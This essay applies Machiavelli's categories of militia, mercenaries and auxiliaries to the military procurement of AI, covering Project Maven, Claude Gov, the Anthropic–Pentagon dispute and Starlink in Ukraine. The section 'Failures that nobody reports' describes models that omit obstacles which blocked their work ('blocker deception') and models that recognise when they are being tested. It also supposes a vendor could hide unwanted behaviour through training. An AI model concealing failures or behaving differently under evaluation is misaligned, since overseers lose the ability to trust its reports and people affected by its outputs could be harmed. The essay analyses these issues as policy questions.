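The government was partly to blame for Prato's fall. Soderini left a small garrison to face an army though he had more troops in Florence, and he turned down a chance to buy the Spanish off. In the *Discourses*, Machiavelli blames the defeat on the people's pride in refusing a Spanish offer. These decisions help explain why Prato fell, but not why the garrison gave way so quickly once the Spanish got through the wall.

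### Machiavelli's defence

In the first book of *The Art of War*, Cosimo Rucellai tells Fabrizio that many wise men have condemned the militia. They argue that a state will be lost if it trusts a useless militia, and that whoever commands a good one can take the state for himself. They fear uselessness more, because the men lack experience and are forced to serve, and they say nobody does anything well when forced.

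This is almost the dilemma Machiavelli had used against hired captains, but here he has Fabrizio reject it. Fabrizio says that training can make up for inexperience, and that his mixture of willingness and compulsion avoids the discontent that force alone would cause. On the danger of a coup, he replies that tyrants come from bad institutions, not from weapons that citizens hold by law. Treating the two cases differently is reasonable if the laws control the commander, as they did in Florence. But critics could not have known that in advance, and the rules about constables suggest that Machiavelli didn't want to rely on the soldiers' goodwill.

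Fabrizio's answer to the charge that the militia was useless concerns the defeat at Prato, though he never names it. He says that no form of organisation can guarantee victory, since even the Romans and Hannibal lost battles, and that critics should not judge the militia by one defeat. An army that has lost can also win, he argues, so the Florentines should correct what went wrong. He blames the militia's organisation, which was not yet perfect, rather than the method itself.

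Fabrizio is right that a single defeat does not settle whether the militia was useless, but Prato was an unusually bad one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a sound militia would lose such a fight 40 per cent of the time and a useless one 95 per cent of the time. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should then be about 70 per cent sure that the militia was useless, which is well short of proof. But the militia at Prato ran after slight resistance. If a sound militia would lose that way one time in ten, and a useless one six times in ten, the figure rises to about 86 per cent. Rome and Hannibal are also poor comparisons, because they had won many battles, while the militia's only real success was a blockade.

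Machiavelli did not give hired troops the same benefit of the doubt. He condemned Venice's whole system because of its defeat at Vailà, although the Venetians could equally have said that their army needed correcting. His defence of the militia is also hard to refute, because anyone can blame a defeat on imperfect organisation, much as Machiavelli explained away Hawkwood's loyalty.

A fairer test would compare the militia with the soldiers Florence would otherwise have hired, who might have done no better. In 1501 the real Fabrizio Colonna, a professional soldier, helped to command the defence of Capua, near Naples, but French and papal troops took the town and massacred its people. In *The Art of War*, his character lists Capua among recently sacked towns, along with Tortona, Brescia and Ravenna, but doesn't mention Prato. Bowd suggests that Machiavelli may have omitted Prato out of tact,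 because he published the book in Florence while the Medici were in power.

Colonna is an odd choice to argue for the militia in other ways too. Colish notes that he was a hired captain who had never used the methods he recommends, and that he had served Spain, whose soldiers destroyed the militia. She explains Machiavelli's choice partly as a quiet criticism of the Medici, who had married into the Orsini, a Roman family and old enemies of the Colonna. She also links it to a literary custom among fifteenth-century Italian writers, who liked to give arguments to people known to believe or do the opposite. Poggio Bracciolini, for example, had a man with a reputation for greed attack avarice, and told a puzzled reader that a good argument is good whoever makes it.

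That explains the choice well enough, but it also makes Fabrizio's support weak as expert testimony. At the start, Cosimo asks him why he has never fought in the ancient way himself. By the end, Fabrizio admits that his reforms would need a ruler who could raise at least 15,000 or 20,000 men from the ruler's own subjects, and would not work with the soldiers Fabrizio has.

The hardest problem for the defence is that the obvious remedy for inexperienced soldiers, more training under officers who stay with them, could make the militia less safe for Florence. Men who drill all year have to live on military pay, and Fabrizio thinks soldiers with no other trade are a danger to the state. Officers who stay for years build up the personal authority that the annual moves were meant to prevent. Florence could have made some improvements without going that far, by drilling more often or paying for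 better constables. But although it controlled its own soldiers, it could not have made them as skilled as Spanish veterans without giving up much of what made the militia safe.

That control also belonged to whoever governed Florence. The leading families had feared that a militia would end up serving a prince. The Medici revived the militia in 1515 under their own authority, as Senchenko notes, but did not give Machiavelli his job back.

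## How do armed forces obtain AI today, and who can change or withdraw it?

Florence's government could call out its militia, move its officers or disband it without asking anyone. Armed forces that buy AI share such powers with the companies that supply it, and sometimes with those companies' home government. The United States is the best-documented case, because two lawsuits have put many of the details on the public record.

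### The Maven Smart System

US forces use the Maven Smart System in many of their targeting operations. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, trace it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to get technology companies to help find targets and analyse intelligence. Google, the main partner, withdrew a year later after thousands of its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over its contract. The system collects data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, and its AI tools use the data to recommend what to strike. It has contributed to strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran.

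Use of the Maven Smart System has grown quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands a month later.

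The military is also giving up alternatives to Maven. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). *Maven Smart System στο οπλοστάσιο των ΗΠΑ* (iGuRu.gr, 2026) relays a Reuters report on a Pentagon memo that would make Maven a programme of record, which brings long-term funding.

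US taxpayers paid for Maven's development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the US military and its allies. Toh and Mullins add that Maven's AI tools include language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. A single targeting recommendation may therefore depend on the military's data, Palantir's platform and a third company's model, and the three owners have different powers over the result.

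Most of this is staff work, but it can still start a battle. Reason, an American magazine, recounts a CNN story about an official at US Special Operations Command who used a chatbot to help write a report about a Chinese ship carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. US forces nearly attacked the ship before they realised that the chatbot's output had misled the official. Another official told CNN that the command's AI tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

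### Hosted, installed and handed over

Companies supply models to armed forces in three main ways, which leave them with very different powers.

| Arrangement | Who can update the model? | Who can restrict it? | Who can switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor hosts it | The vendor, at any time | The vendor, through training, filters and terms of use | The vendor |
| The client runs the vendor's model on classified networks | Nobody can update it in place; the vendor offers a new version and the client decides whether to install it | The vendor, through training before delivery and through the contract | The client, or a contractor running the machines for it |
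| The client holds the weights and may modify them | The client, by retraining it | The client, though the original training still has effects | The client |

With a hosted model, the vendor can change what the client gets from one day to the next. It can replace the model, add a filter that blocks some requests, or close the account. The client can look for another supplier but can't keep using a version the vendor has removed.

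Safeguards written for the public can also unintentionally hinder an agency's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic worked promptly with its partners to fix this. The court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence.

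The same order describes in unusual detail a model on classified networks. Claude Gov is a version of Claude for national security work, and the Defense Department has used it since March 2025 on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's role in deployment ends once it has provided the model to the department or to a main contractor. Anthropic then cannot see the department's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. A monitoring tool scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot intervene.

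Anthropic also can't update a Claude model in place. It has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it. No one rebutted this evidence, but it covers only Anthropic's powers, not what Palantir or a cloud company could do to the platform or machines the model runs on.

Anthropic can still influence an installed model in three ways. It decides how to train the model before delivery, it can set conditions in the contract, and it can decline to supply the next version. Declining would harm the department only gradually, since the old version would keep working while competitors' models improved. The contract conditions depend on the department's honesty, because Anthropic can't enforce them technically or directly see what the department does.

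The Pentagon could stop using Claude but apparently could not retrain it. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, an official told Axios in February 2026 that the government might force Anthropic to adapt the model to the Pentagon's needs. That threat would make little sense if the Pentagon could have retrained Claude itself.

A client that holds a model's weights depends least on the vendor. If the model is open-weight, its developer can't recall a copy already downloaded. But the client then has to find the engineers, computing power and data to improve the model, and the developer has no obligation to give the client a new version.

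### Starlink in Ukraine

No public record shows an AI company cutting off an army in the middle of an operation. The closest well-documented case involves Starlink, the satellite internet service from Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Ukraine's forces have relied on it since 2022. They hold the terminals, many of which allied governments paid for, but SpaceX runs the satellites and decides where the service works.

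SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones, because it had never meant the service to be a weapon. Musk said later that year that he had refused an emergency request to turn on coverage as far as Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson had written in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk switched the coverage off during the attack, but Isaacson then corrected himself, because coverage there had never been on.

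Reuters reported a more serious case in July 2025. It said that Musk had ordered a SpaceX engineer to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine, including around Kherson, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022. It cited three people familiar with the order and said that soldiers lost their communications. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate.

The refusal over Crimea is well established, but the shutdown around Kherson is contested. Whether or not the shutdown happened, having the terminals gave Ukraine no control over coverage. A client using a hosted AI model would be in the same position, but Anthropic has no comparable control over Claude Gov.

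### The two uses Anthropic refused

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to integrate AI across the department. OpenAI, Google and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, got deals of the same size that year. Anthropic's terms for defence work were already looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

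That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, another of the department's AI platforms. The department wanted Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

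Anthropic gave different reasons for the two restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. That is close to a manufacturer's warning about what a product can safely do, and Anthropic had tested the product. On surveillance, the company argued that AI allows things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. This was partly a judgment about what the law ought to forbid, and an AI company has less special expertise in that.

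The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said that one private company could not set the military's rules. On this view, Congress, the courts and the military's own commanders decide what soldiers may do, and a supplier that dislikes the result can decline the business. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a system that forces depend on.

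For example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. That would worry any commander, though the court treated the leaders' statement as an offer to allow exceptions. As a second example, Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. He identified no attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

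Neither side described an operation that the restrictions had blocked. According to Understanding AI, the Pentagon insisted that it had no immediate plans for either use. The two sides disagreed about who would decide whether to allow these uses if the Pentagon ever planned them.

### The designation of February 2026

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the "all lawful uses" clause. If he refused, the department would either declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th.

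On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on them. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation just over an hour later and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

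Michael made the formal case for the designation in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the department would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also cited the company's insistence on its terms and its statements to the press.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had used two different laws. According to Anthropic's brief to the appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026), the case there concerned a procurement statute separate from the one at issue in California. The company could therefore win one case and lose the other.

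| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 March | The California court suspended the government's measures |
| 8 April | The Washington court refused to suspend the designation before it |
| 27 August | The California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The Washington court upheld the designation before it, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case |

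The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly. It also found that the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Officials were also still discussing work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. But the judge said the department was free to choose another vendor.

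The majority in Washington decided that the department had reason to worry about Claude. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not do work the department considered authorised. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a security risk.

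The rulings conflict less about the technology than they seem to. Anthropic can't change a model once the department has installed it, as the California court found, but it does choose how to train the model before delivery, which is what worried the majority in Washington. The department can test for hidden behaviour, but only up to a point. Suppose a model misbehaves on one request in 10,000. The chance that a test of n random requests will catch it is

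1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

which is about 10 per cent for 1,000 requests and 63 per cent for 10,000. A model that misbehaved only under some rare condition that the testers hadn't thought of could pass a much longer test. (The figures are invented.)

The worry is reasonable, but it applies to every company that trains a model for the military. The department argued that its dispute with Anthropic made the company less trustworthy than the others. That may be true, but Anthropic had stated its limits explicitly and offered to help the department move to another supplier, which a company planning secret sabotage would have little reason to do.

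The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

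### The vendors that replaced it

The Pentagon took longer than planned to remove Claude. In early March it gave its offices 180 days to do so, but on 11 September it was still preparing to move the last classified work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Korean news site iNews24 relayed a BBC report of 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Three weeks later, Toh and Mullins still doubted that the military had stopped relying on them. The difficulty of replacing a model that people already rely on matters for mixed forces, which a later section discusses.

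OpenAI, Google and xAI have taken over much of the work. In January, Hegseth ordered that all AI contracts include an "any lawful use" provision, and in February he told Amodei that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Toh and Mullins say only that the newer deals "appear to" give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models.

OpenAI's deal may include some safeguards. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei wrote about a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had supposedly agreed on, and dismissed it as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, so his description is weak evidence of how the layer works.

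A vendor that accepts "any lawful use" gives up its contractual say over which lawful missions the model is used for, but keeps control over training. If it also hosts the model, it can still technically change or stop the service, even where the contract forbids it to. The Pentagon therefore won the argument over permitted uses without necessarily becoming less dependent on the companies. Toh and Mullins complain more broadly that the military is mostly renting its AI and has limited capacity to oversee it. They want the government to rebuild its own expertise.

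### The government behind the vendor

The dispute also showed how much power a government has over an AI company in its own country. The US government threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude on the government's terms, and when Hegseth banned the company, he also ordered it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. A foreign government that buys from an American company has no such power, and the US government can interfere with its supply.

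On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what companies may provide to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports this, and also that OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that these interventions amount to a licensing system in practice.

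This cutoff lasted less than three weeks and was not a military one. But a foreign army that relied on a hosted copy of either model would have lost access for that time, even if Anthropic had wanted to keep providing the model and the contract had no restrictions. A copy on the army's own machines could have kept running, though Anthropic might not have been allowed to replace it or help maintain it.

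Allies that license Maven face the same risk. They depend on Palantir for the platform and on other American companies for some of the models inside it, and the US government may be able to restrict both. A contract can define Palantir's obligations to them, but it can't prevent the Commerce Department from imposing restrictions.

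## Do AI systems supplied by a company behave like mercenaries?

A company that sells AI to an army resembles a hired captain, because it works for pay and has plans of its own. The AI system itself is much less like a hired soldier. It may still fail when the fighting starts, but for reasons unrelated to pay.

### Dogs, centaurs and captains

Hardly anyone seems to have applied Machiavelli's categories to AI, so anyone who makes the comparison has to argue from his texts. Writers on military AI have preferred other analogies, and *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) discusses several. Thinking of AI as simply a machine works less well as systems become more opaque and harder to predict. Comparing it to a child overstates its unpredictability, because children in a war are less predictable than any system an army ought to use. Military theorists increasingly use the centaur, half man and half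 horse, to represent a person and a machine working together, but it understates how much an AI system can do independently. The paper's preferred analogy treats soldiers as animal handlers, who can shape an animal's behaviour but have to keep watching it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) instead compares military AI with nuclear weapons, mainly to work out how states might limit it.

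None of these comparisons deals with ownership, which is the kind of problem Machiavelli's categories address. An army dog belongs to the same army as its handler, while an AI system may belong to a company that has other customers and its own opinions about how soldiers should use the system.

AI companies only partly fit a modern definition of "mercenary". *Mercenaries and War* (McFate 2019) defines a mercenary as an armed civilian who is paid to do military work in a foreign conflict zone. A courier company that delivered parcels to Kabul during the war in Afghanistan doesn't count, because delivering parcels isn't specifically military work, but a civilian who trained troops there does. Choosing targets is clearly military work, so a company that did it would be closer to the trainer than to the courier. But AI companies mostly sell tools for soldiers to use, and their staff are unarmed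 and usually far from the war.

### The company and the machine

Machiavelli made separate arguments about ordinary hired soldiers and their captains. A company that supplies AI is in the captain's position because the client pays it, it hopes for more contracts, and it can take its services elsewhere. The machine does some of the soldiers' work, but it earns no wages and has no life to lose, so the argument that weighs a soldier's pay against the risk of death does not apply to it. A model on a classified network will process a request the same way during a bombardment as at any other time, as long as it has power.

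Machiavelli's explanation of why hired soldiers run away therefore doesn't apply to machines. Neither do the usual remedies, since an army can't make a model more reliable by offering it a bonus or threatening to punish it.

The company does have something to lose when a war gets worse. Its employees may object, customers in other countries may leave, and the enemy may attack its satellites or data centres. Its head may also be unwilling to take part, as when Elon Musk refused to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea. An employer's worry about reluctance therefore applies to the company's management. Armed contractors can be reluctant too. McFate has seen them turn down jobs on political grounds, and says some Americans will never take money from Russia or China.

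### Good results among friends

Machiavelli also complained that hired troops had looked brave only because they fought one another under rules that suited both sides. This complaint doesn't depend on his theory of pay, and it applies fairly well to machines. An army could make the same mistake if it judged an AI system on tests that resemble its training, then used it in a war where conditions were different.

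A high score can also hide how unreliable a system is. Suppose a model takes an exam of 500 questions. It always gets 400 of them right, but it misses each of the other 100 on one try in five. (The figures are invented.)

On one run of the exam, the model gets about 20 questions wrong and scores 96 per cent. Someone who gave it the exam only once would find those 20 errors but couldn't know about the other 80 questions that it sometimes misses.

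An army has to repeat an exercise several times, varying it slightly each time, because a system that worked in last month's exercise may have been lucky on questions that it often gets wrong.

In war, such a system is likely to do worse than its average score, because the enemy will look for situations it gets wrong and recreate them. People may also have less time to catch its errors. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that military leaders credit Project Maven with greatly reducing the time they need to identify and strike targets.

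### Failures that nobody reports

A commander can see that a soldier has run away, but may not know when a machine has failed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's tests of whether models behave as intended, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's safety document for the models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers this problem under the name "blocker deception". OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, made these omissions much less common.

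Suppose an officer asks a model to check a list of proposed targets against a register of hospitals, and the register won't open. If the model stopped and reported the problem, it would delay the officer. If it returned the list without comment, the officer would believe it had checked the targets, and someone might bomb a hospital.

Italian cities had a similar difficulty with hired companies, because their inspectors could count horses and weapons but couldn't easily tell how hard the men were fighting. A client has some advantages over those inspectors, because it can run the same task a thousand times, remove a necessary file from some of the runs, and count how often the model reports that the file is missing.

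Such trials have limits. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. He expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good result in peacetime is weak evidence of how it would behave in war, just as a bloodless battle between two Italian captains was weak evidence of how their troops would fight a serious enemy.

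How much of this applies to war is uncertain. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that military AI will probably have the same weaknesses as other AI. That is a reasonable starting assumption where armed forces use commercial models or close relatives of them, and the chatbot report that nearly led US forces to attack a Chinese ship is one example. But OpenAI's two tests don't show how reliable a targeting system would be, because armed forces test models before approving them, the tasks are different, and a person may check the output. On the other hand, war involves jamming, smoke, and an enemy who changes his decoys after each failure, none of which are present in a test with a missing file. A decoy that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the rest. Civilian tests are good evidence that these failures happen, but armies will have to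 measure how often they happen in the field.

### What vendors want in peacetime

Machiavelli thought captains did harm in peacetime as well, partly by changing what their employers thought an army should be. In *The Prince* he says they ran down the reputation of infantry to raise their own. A captain without lands couldn't afford many foot soldiers, and having only a few would have given him little authority, so he kept a moderate number of cavalry instead. Machiavelli claims that as a result, an army of 20,000 would have fewer than 2,000 infantry. That is an exaggeration, at least for Anghiari, where about 8,000 of roughly 20,000 men fought on foot. But the motive is believable, because a captain gains when his employer wants the kind of army he can supply.

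AI vendors have the same incentive. Palantir benefits when the Pentagon retires older systems and reorganises its work around Maven, whether or not Maven is the best choice for everyone. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four people from the technology industry as part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it, including Palantir's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer. Venice gave its captains citizenship and noble rank to tie them to the state, and the commissions may have a similar effect. But they also give people from companies that sell to the army a chance to influence what it thinks it needs.

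The companies also spend money on politics. OpenAI's disclosed federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Much larger sums have gone to political groups involved in elections. Leading the Future, which opposes strict regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards.

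This is a kind of ambition, since the companies and their leaders are trying to influence a government that regulates them and buys from them. But it is poor evidence that they want war, because both groups are mainly concerned with how the government should regulate AI, and they are on opposite sides. Machiavelli noted that the rival followers of Sforza and Braccio kept watch on each other. Competition between AI companies may restrain them in the same way, but not on matters where they agree.

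Machiavelli's complaint in *The Art of War*, that people who live by war need it to continue, fits some vendors better than others. Palantir reported revenue of about $4.5 billion for 2025, of which about $1.9 billion came from the US government. Some of that was for civilian agencies, but deep cuts in defence spending would still hurt the company. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. By February 2026 Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of about $14 billion a year, so the agreement accounted for less than 1 per cent of its revenue.

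A company in Anthropic's position can live well in peacetime, so Machiavelli's objection does not apply to it. But the client also has less power over such a company. An Italian captain who disappointed a city risked losing his living, whereas Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and lose little revenue directly. (The supply chain designation threatened much more, because it affected business with other contractors.) A client may therefore have to choose between a vendor that needs its money, and so has an interest in continued military demand, and one that can afford to refuse its terms.

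### Wagner's mutiny

Machiavelli most feared a captain who used his soldiers against his employer. The clearest recent example is Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company.

The Wagner Group's conduct in Syria weakens Machiavelli's argument about pay. McFate recounts that in February 2018 about 500 Wagner men attacked US forces at a gas plant there and kept fighting for four hours under strikes from drones, jets, bombers and gunships. He thinks experts badly underestimate mercenaries. He calls Machiavelli's views on them "spurious" and blames Machiavelli's bad experiences on Machiavelli's own incompetence, arguing that people who don't know how to handle mercenaries shouldn't rent them.

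Four years after McFate wrote that, Russia found its mercenaries hard to handle. Wagner had taken the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut in May 2023, with heavy losses, and Prigozhin had publicly accused the defence ministry of denying his men shells. In June the ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended his independent command. He refused. On 24 June his men occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow, shooting down several military aircraft. Prigozhin called off the march that evening, after the president of Belarus negotiated a deal, and died in a plane crash two months later.

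He could do this because thousands of armed men took orders from him and commanders he had chosen. Many were former convicts who owed their release to Wagner. They also had their own tanks, vehicles and air defences. Wagner had relied on the ministry for shells, but a one-day march didn't require many. President Vladimir Putin said afterwards that the state had paid Wagner's men more than 86 billion roubles, roughly $1 billion, in the year before the mutiny. As with the French army outside Pisa, paying the troops did not give the state command of them.

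Most of Wagner's men in Ukraine were also Russian citizens. On a literal reading of *The Prince*, they would count as Russia's own arms, but they were dangerous because Prigozhin controlled them. The mutiny supports the claim that an employer has little protection if an able captain turns on him, since very few Russian troops tried to stop the column. A single mutiny can't prove the stronger claim that able captains always turn, and Wagner had fought for Russia for about nine years before this one.

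No AI vendor has anything comparable. A company's staff may be very loyal to its head. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them to follow him to Microsoft, and he got his job back within five days. A hired captain's soldiers could leave with him in much the same way. But Altman's employees could take only their skills with them, and they had no means of occupying a headquarters by force.

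SpaceX is closer to the reverse of Wagner. Prigozhin had soldiers but depended on the state for much of their ammunition. SpaceX controls a service that Ukraine's soldiers depend on, so it can stop them from fighting effectively, but it has no soldiers of its own and can't order Ukraine's to turn against their government.

A vendor would come closer to Prigozhin's position if it hosted the model that steered a client's armed drones, because it could then change what the drones did as well as switch them off. No vendor has publicly described such an arrangement, and Anthropic could not control Claude Gov this way because it can't access the model once the Pentagon has installed it. The client's own soldiers would still have to fuel and arm the drones and could refuse to launch more, but that would not stop those already in the air.

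## Are they closer to auxiliaries?

Drones that a vendor steered from its own data centre would fit Machiavelli's description of auxiliaries better than that of mercenaries. They would fight for the client, but the vendor would decide how they behaved and whether they stayed in the air. Most military AI does more routine work, and how well the comparison fits depends on where the model runs, who trained it and which government the vendor answers to.

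### The five tests

The tests need some adapting before they apply to software. Officers both train soldiers and give them orders, but with AI the vendor usually shapes the model's behaviour through training and filters, while the client's staff give it tasks. Recall means taking the system away from the client. A soldier's future is where he will live after the war, and the nearest equivalent for a model is whoever will maintain and replace it.

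| Test | Hosted model, domestic vendor | Hosted model, foreign vendor | Vendor trained the model, client holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The client | The client, or sometimes an ally | The client, though an open-weight model may be free |
| Who appoints the officers? | The vendor shapes its behaviour; the client gives it tasks | The vendor shapes its behaviour; the client gives it tasks | The vendor did the original training; the client can retrain it and gives it tasks |
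| Who can recall it? | The vendor, within limits set by the client's law | The vendor or the vendor's government | Only the client |
| Does it act as one body? | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly, unless the client retrains some copies differently |
| Where does its future lie? | With a company in the client's country | With a company abroad | This copy stays with the client; new versions come from the vendor |

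The client normally pays, as an employer pays mercenaries. But allied governments bought many of Ukraine's Starlink terminals, and an ally could buy another state access to a model in the same way. If that ally were the vendor's own government, the arrangement would be close to auxiliaries in the strict sense, where the sender pays. A client can also download an open-weight model for free, but it still has to pay for the computers to run it on.

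An analyst who uses a hosted model chooses the question, but the vendor has already influenced which questions the model answers well, answers badly or refuses, and can change this overnight. This is true whether the vendor is domestic or foreign. A client that holds the weights can retrain the model, which is a bit like keeping a lent regiment and replacing its officers.

The two hosted models differ most over recall. Either vendor can close the client's account, but a domestic vendor is subject to the laws of the client's government, which may be able to order it to keep providing the service, as Hegseth ordered Anthropic to do when he banned it. A foreign client can't give that order, and the vendor's own government may order it to stop. Nobody can recall weights that the client has copied onto its own machines.

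Clients that hold their own copy of a model can use it for as long as they like, even after the vendor decides that hosting it is no longer worthwhile.

By these tests, the foreign hosted model is much like the duke's archers after the port has refunded their wages. The client pays, but it has no authority over the people who control the system. The domestic hosted model is harder to place, because the client's government can partly override the vendor. Where the client holds the weights, it controls recall as a state does with its own troops. The remaining doubts are about how the vendor trained the model and who will replace it.

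### Copies of one model

Machiavelli feared auxiliaries partly because they were "all united". Copies of a model are more alike than the soldiers of any regiment because they run on the same weights, so they tend to fail at the same time.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an army runs 200 copies of an AI system during an operation. There is a 2 per cent chance that something sets off a flaw they share, and if it does, 90 per cent of them fail. On average, between three and four copies fail per operation. Two hundred soldiers who each had an independent 1.8 per cent chance of failing would have the same average, but more than a dozen of them would fail together in fewer than one operation in 10,000. With the copies, about 180 fail together in one operation out of fifty. An army can usually cope with three or four failures, but it may lose a war if nine-tenths of a system it relies on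 fails at once.

Copies of a model also don't need to conspire to act alike. The legions at Capua had to talk to one another to form a plot, and the consul Rutilus tried to break it up by separating them. Separating copies of a model wouldn't prevent this, because their likeness doesn't depend on contact. Using models from different vendors might help, as long as they don't share a flaw.

Auxiliaries, though, are united because they obey one ruler, whereas copies that share a flaw aren't obeying anybody. If 180 copies make the same mistake, the result may be a disaster, but not an attempt to take over the state. Copies become a united body in Machiavelli's full sense only if someone can give them all the same instruction, which a vendor that hosts them can do with a single update.

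### Saul's armour

Nearly all of Machiavelli's examples are about men, but one in *The Prince* is about equipment. When David offered to fight Goliath, King Saul gave David his own weapons. David put them on, said he could not use them, and went out with his sling and his knife. Machiavelli concludes that other people's arms fall off, "weigh you down" or "bind you fast".

Saul wanted David to win, but his armor still didn't suit David. A model can likewise be a bad fit for a client even if the vendor is friendly, because the vendor's choices affect how the model does the client's work. For example, Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts because of safeguards meant for the public.

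When the client holds the weights, the main reason left for comparing the model with auxiliaries is that the vendor shaped its dispositions. The vendor can no longer give the model orders, but it chose the training data and decided which answers training would reward. The client can retrain the model, but it will be altering dispositions it didn't choose and may not fully understand.

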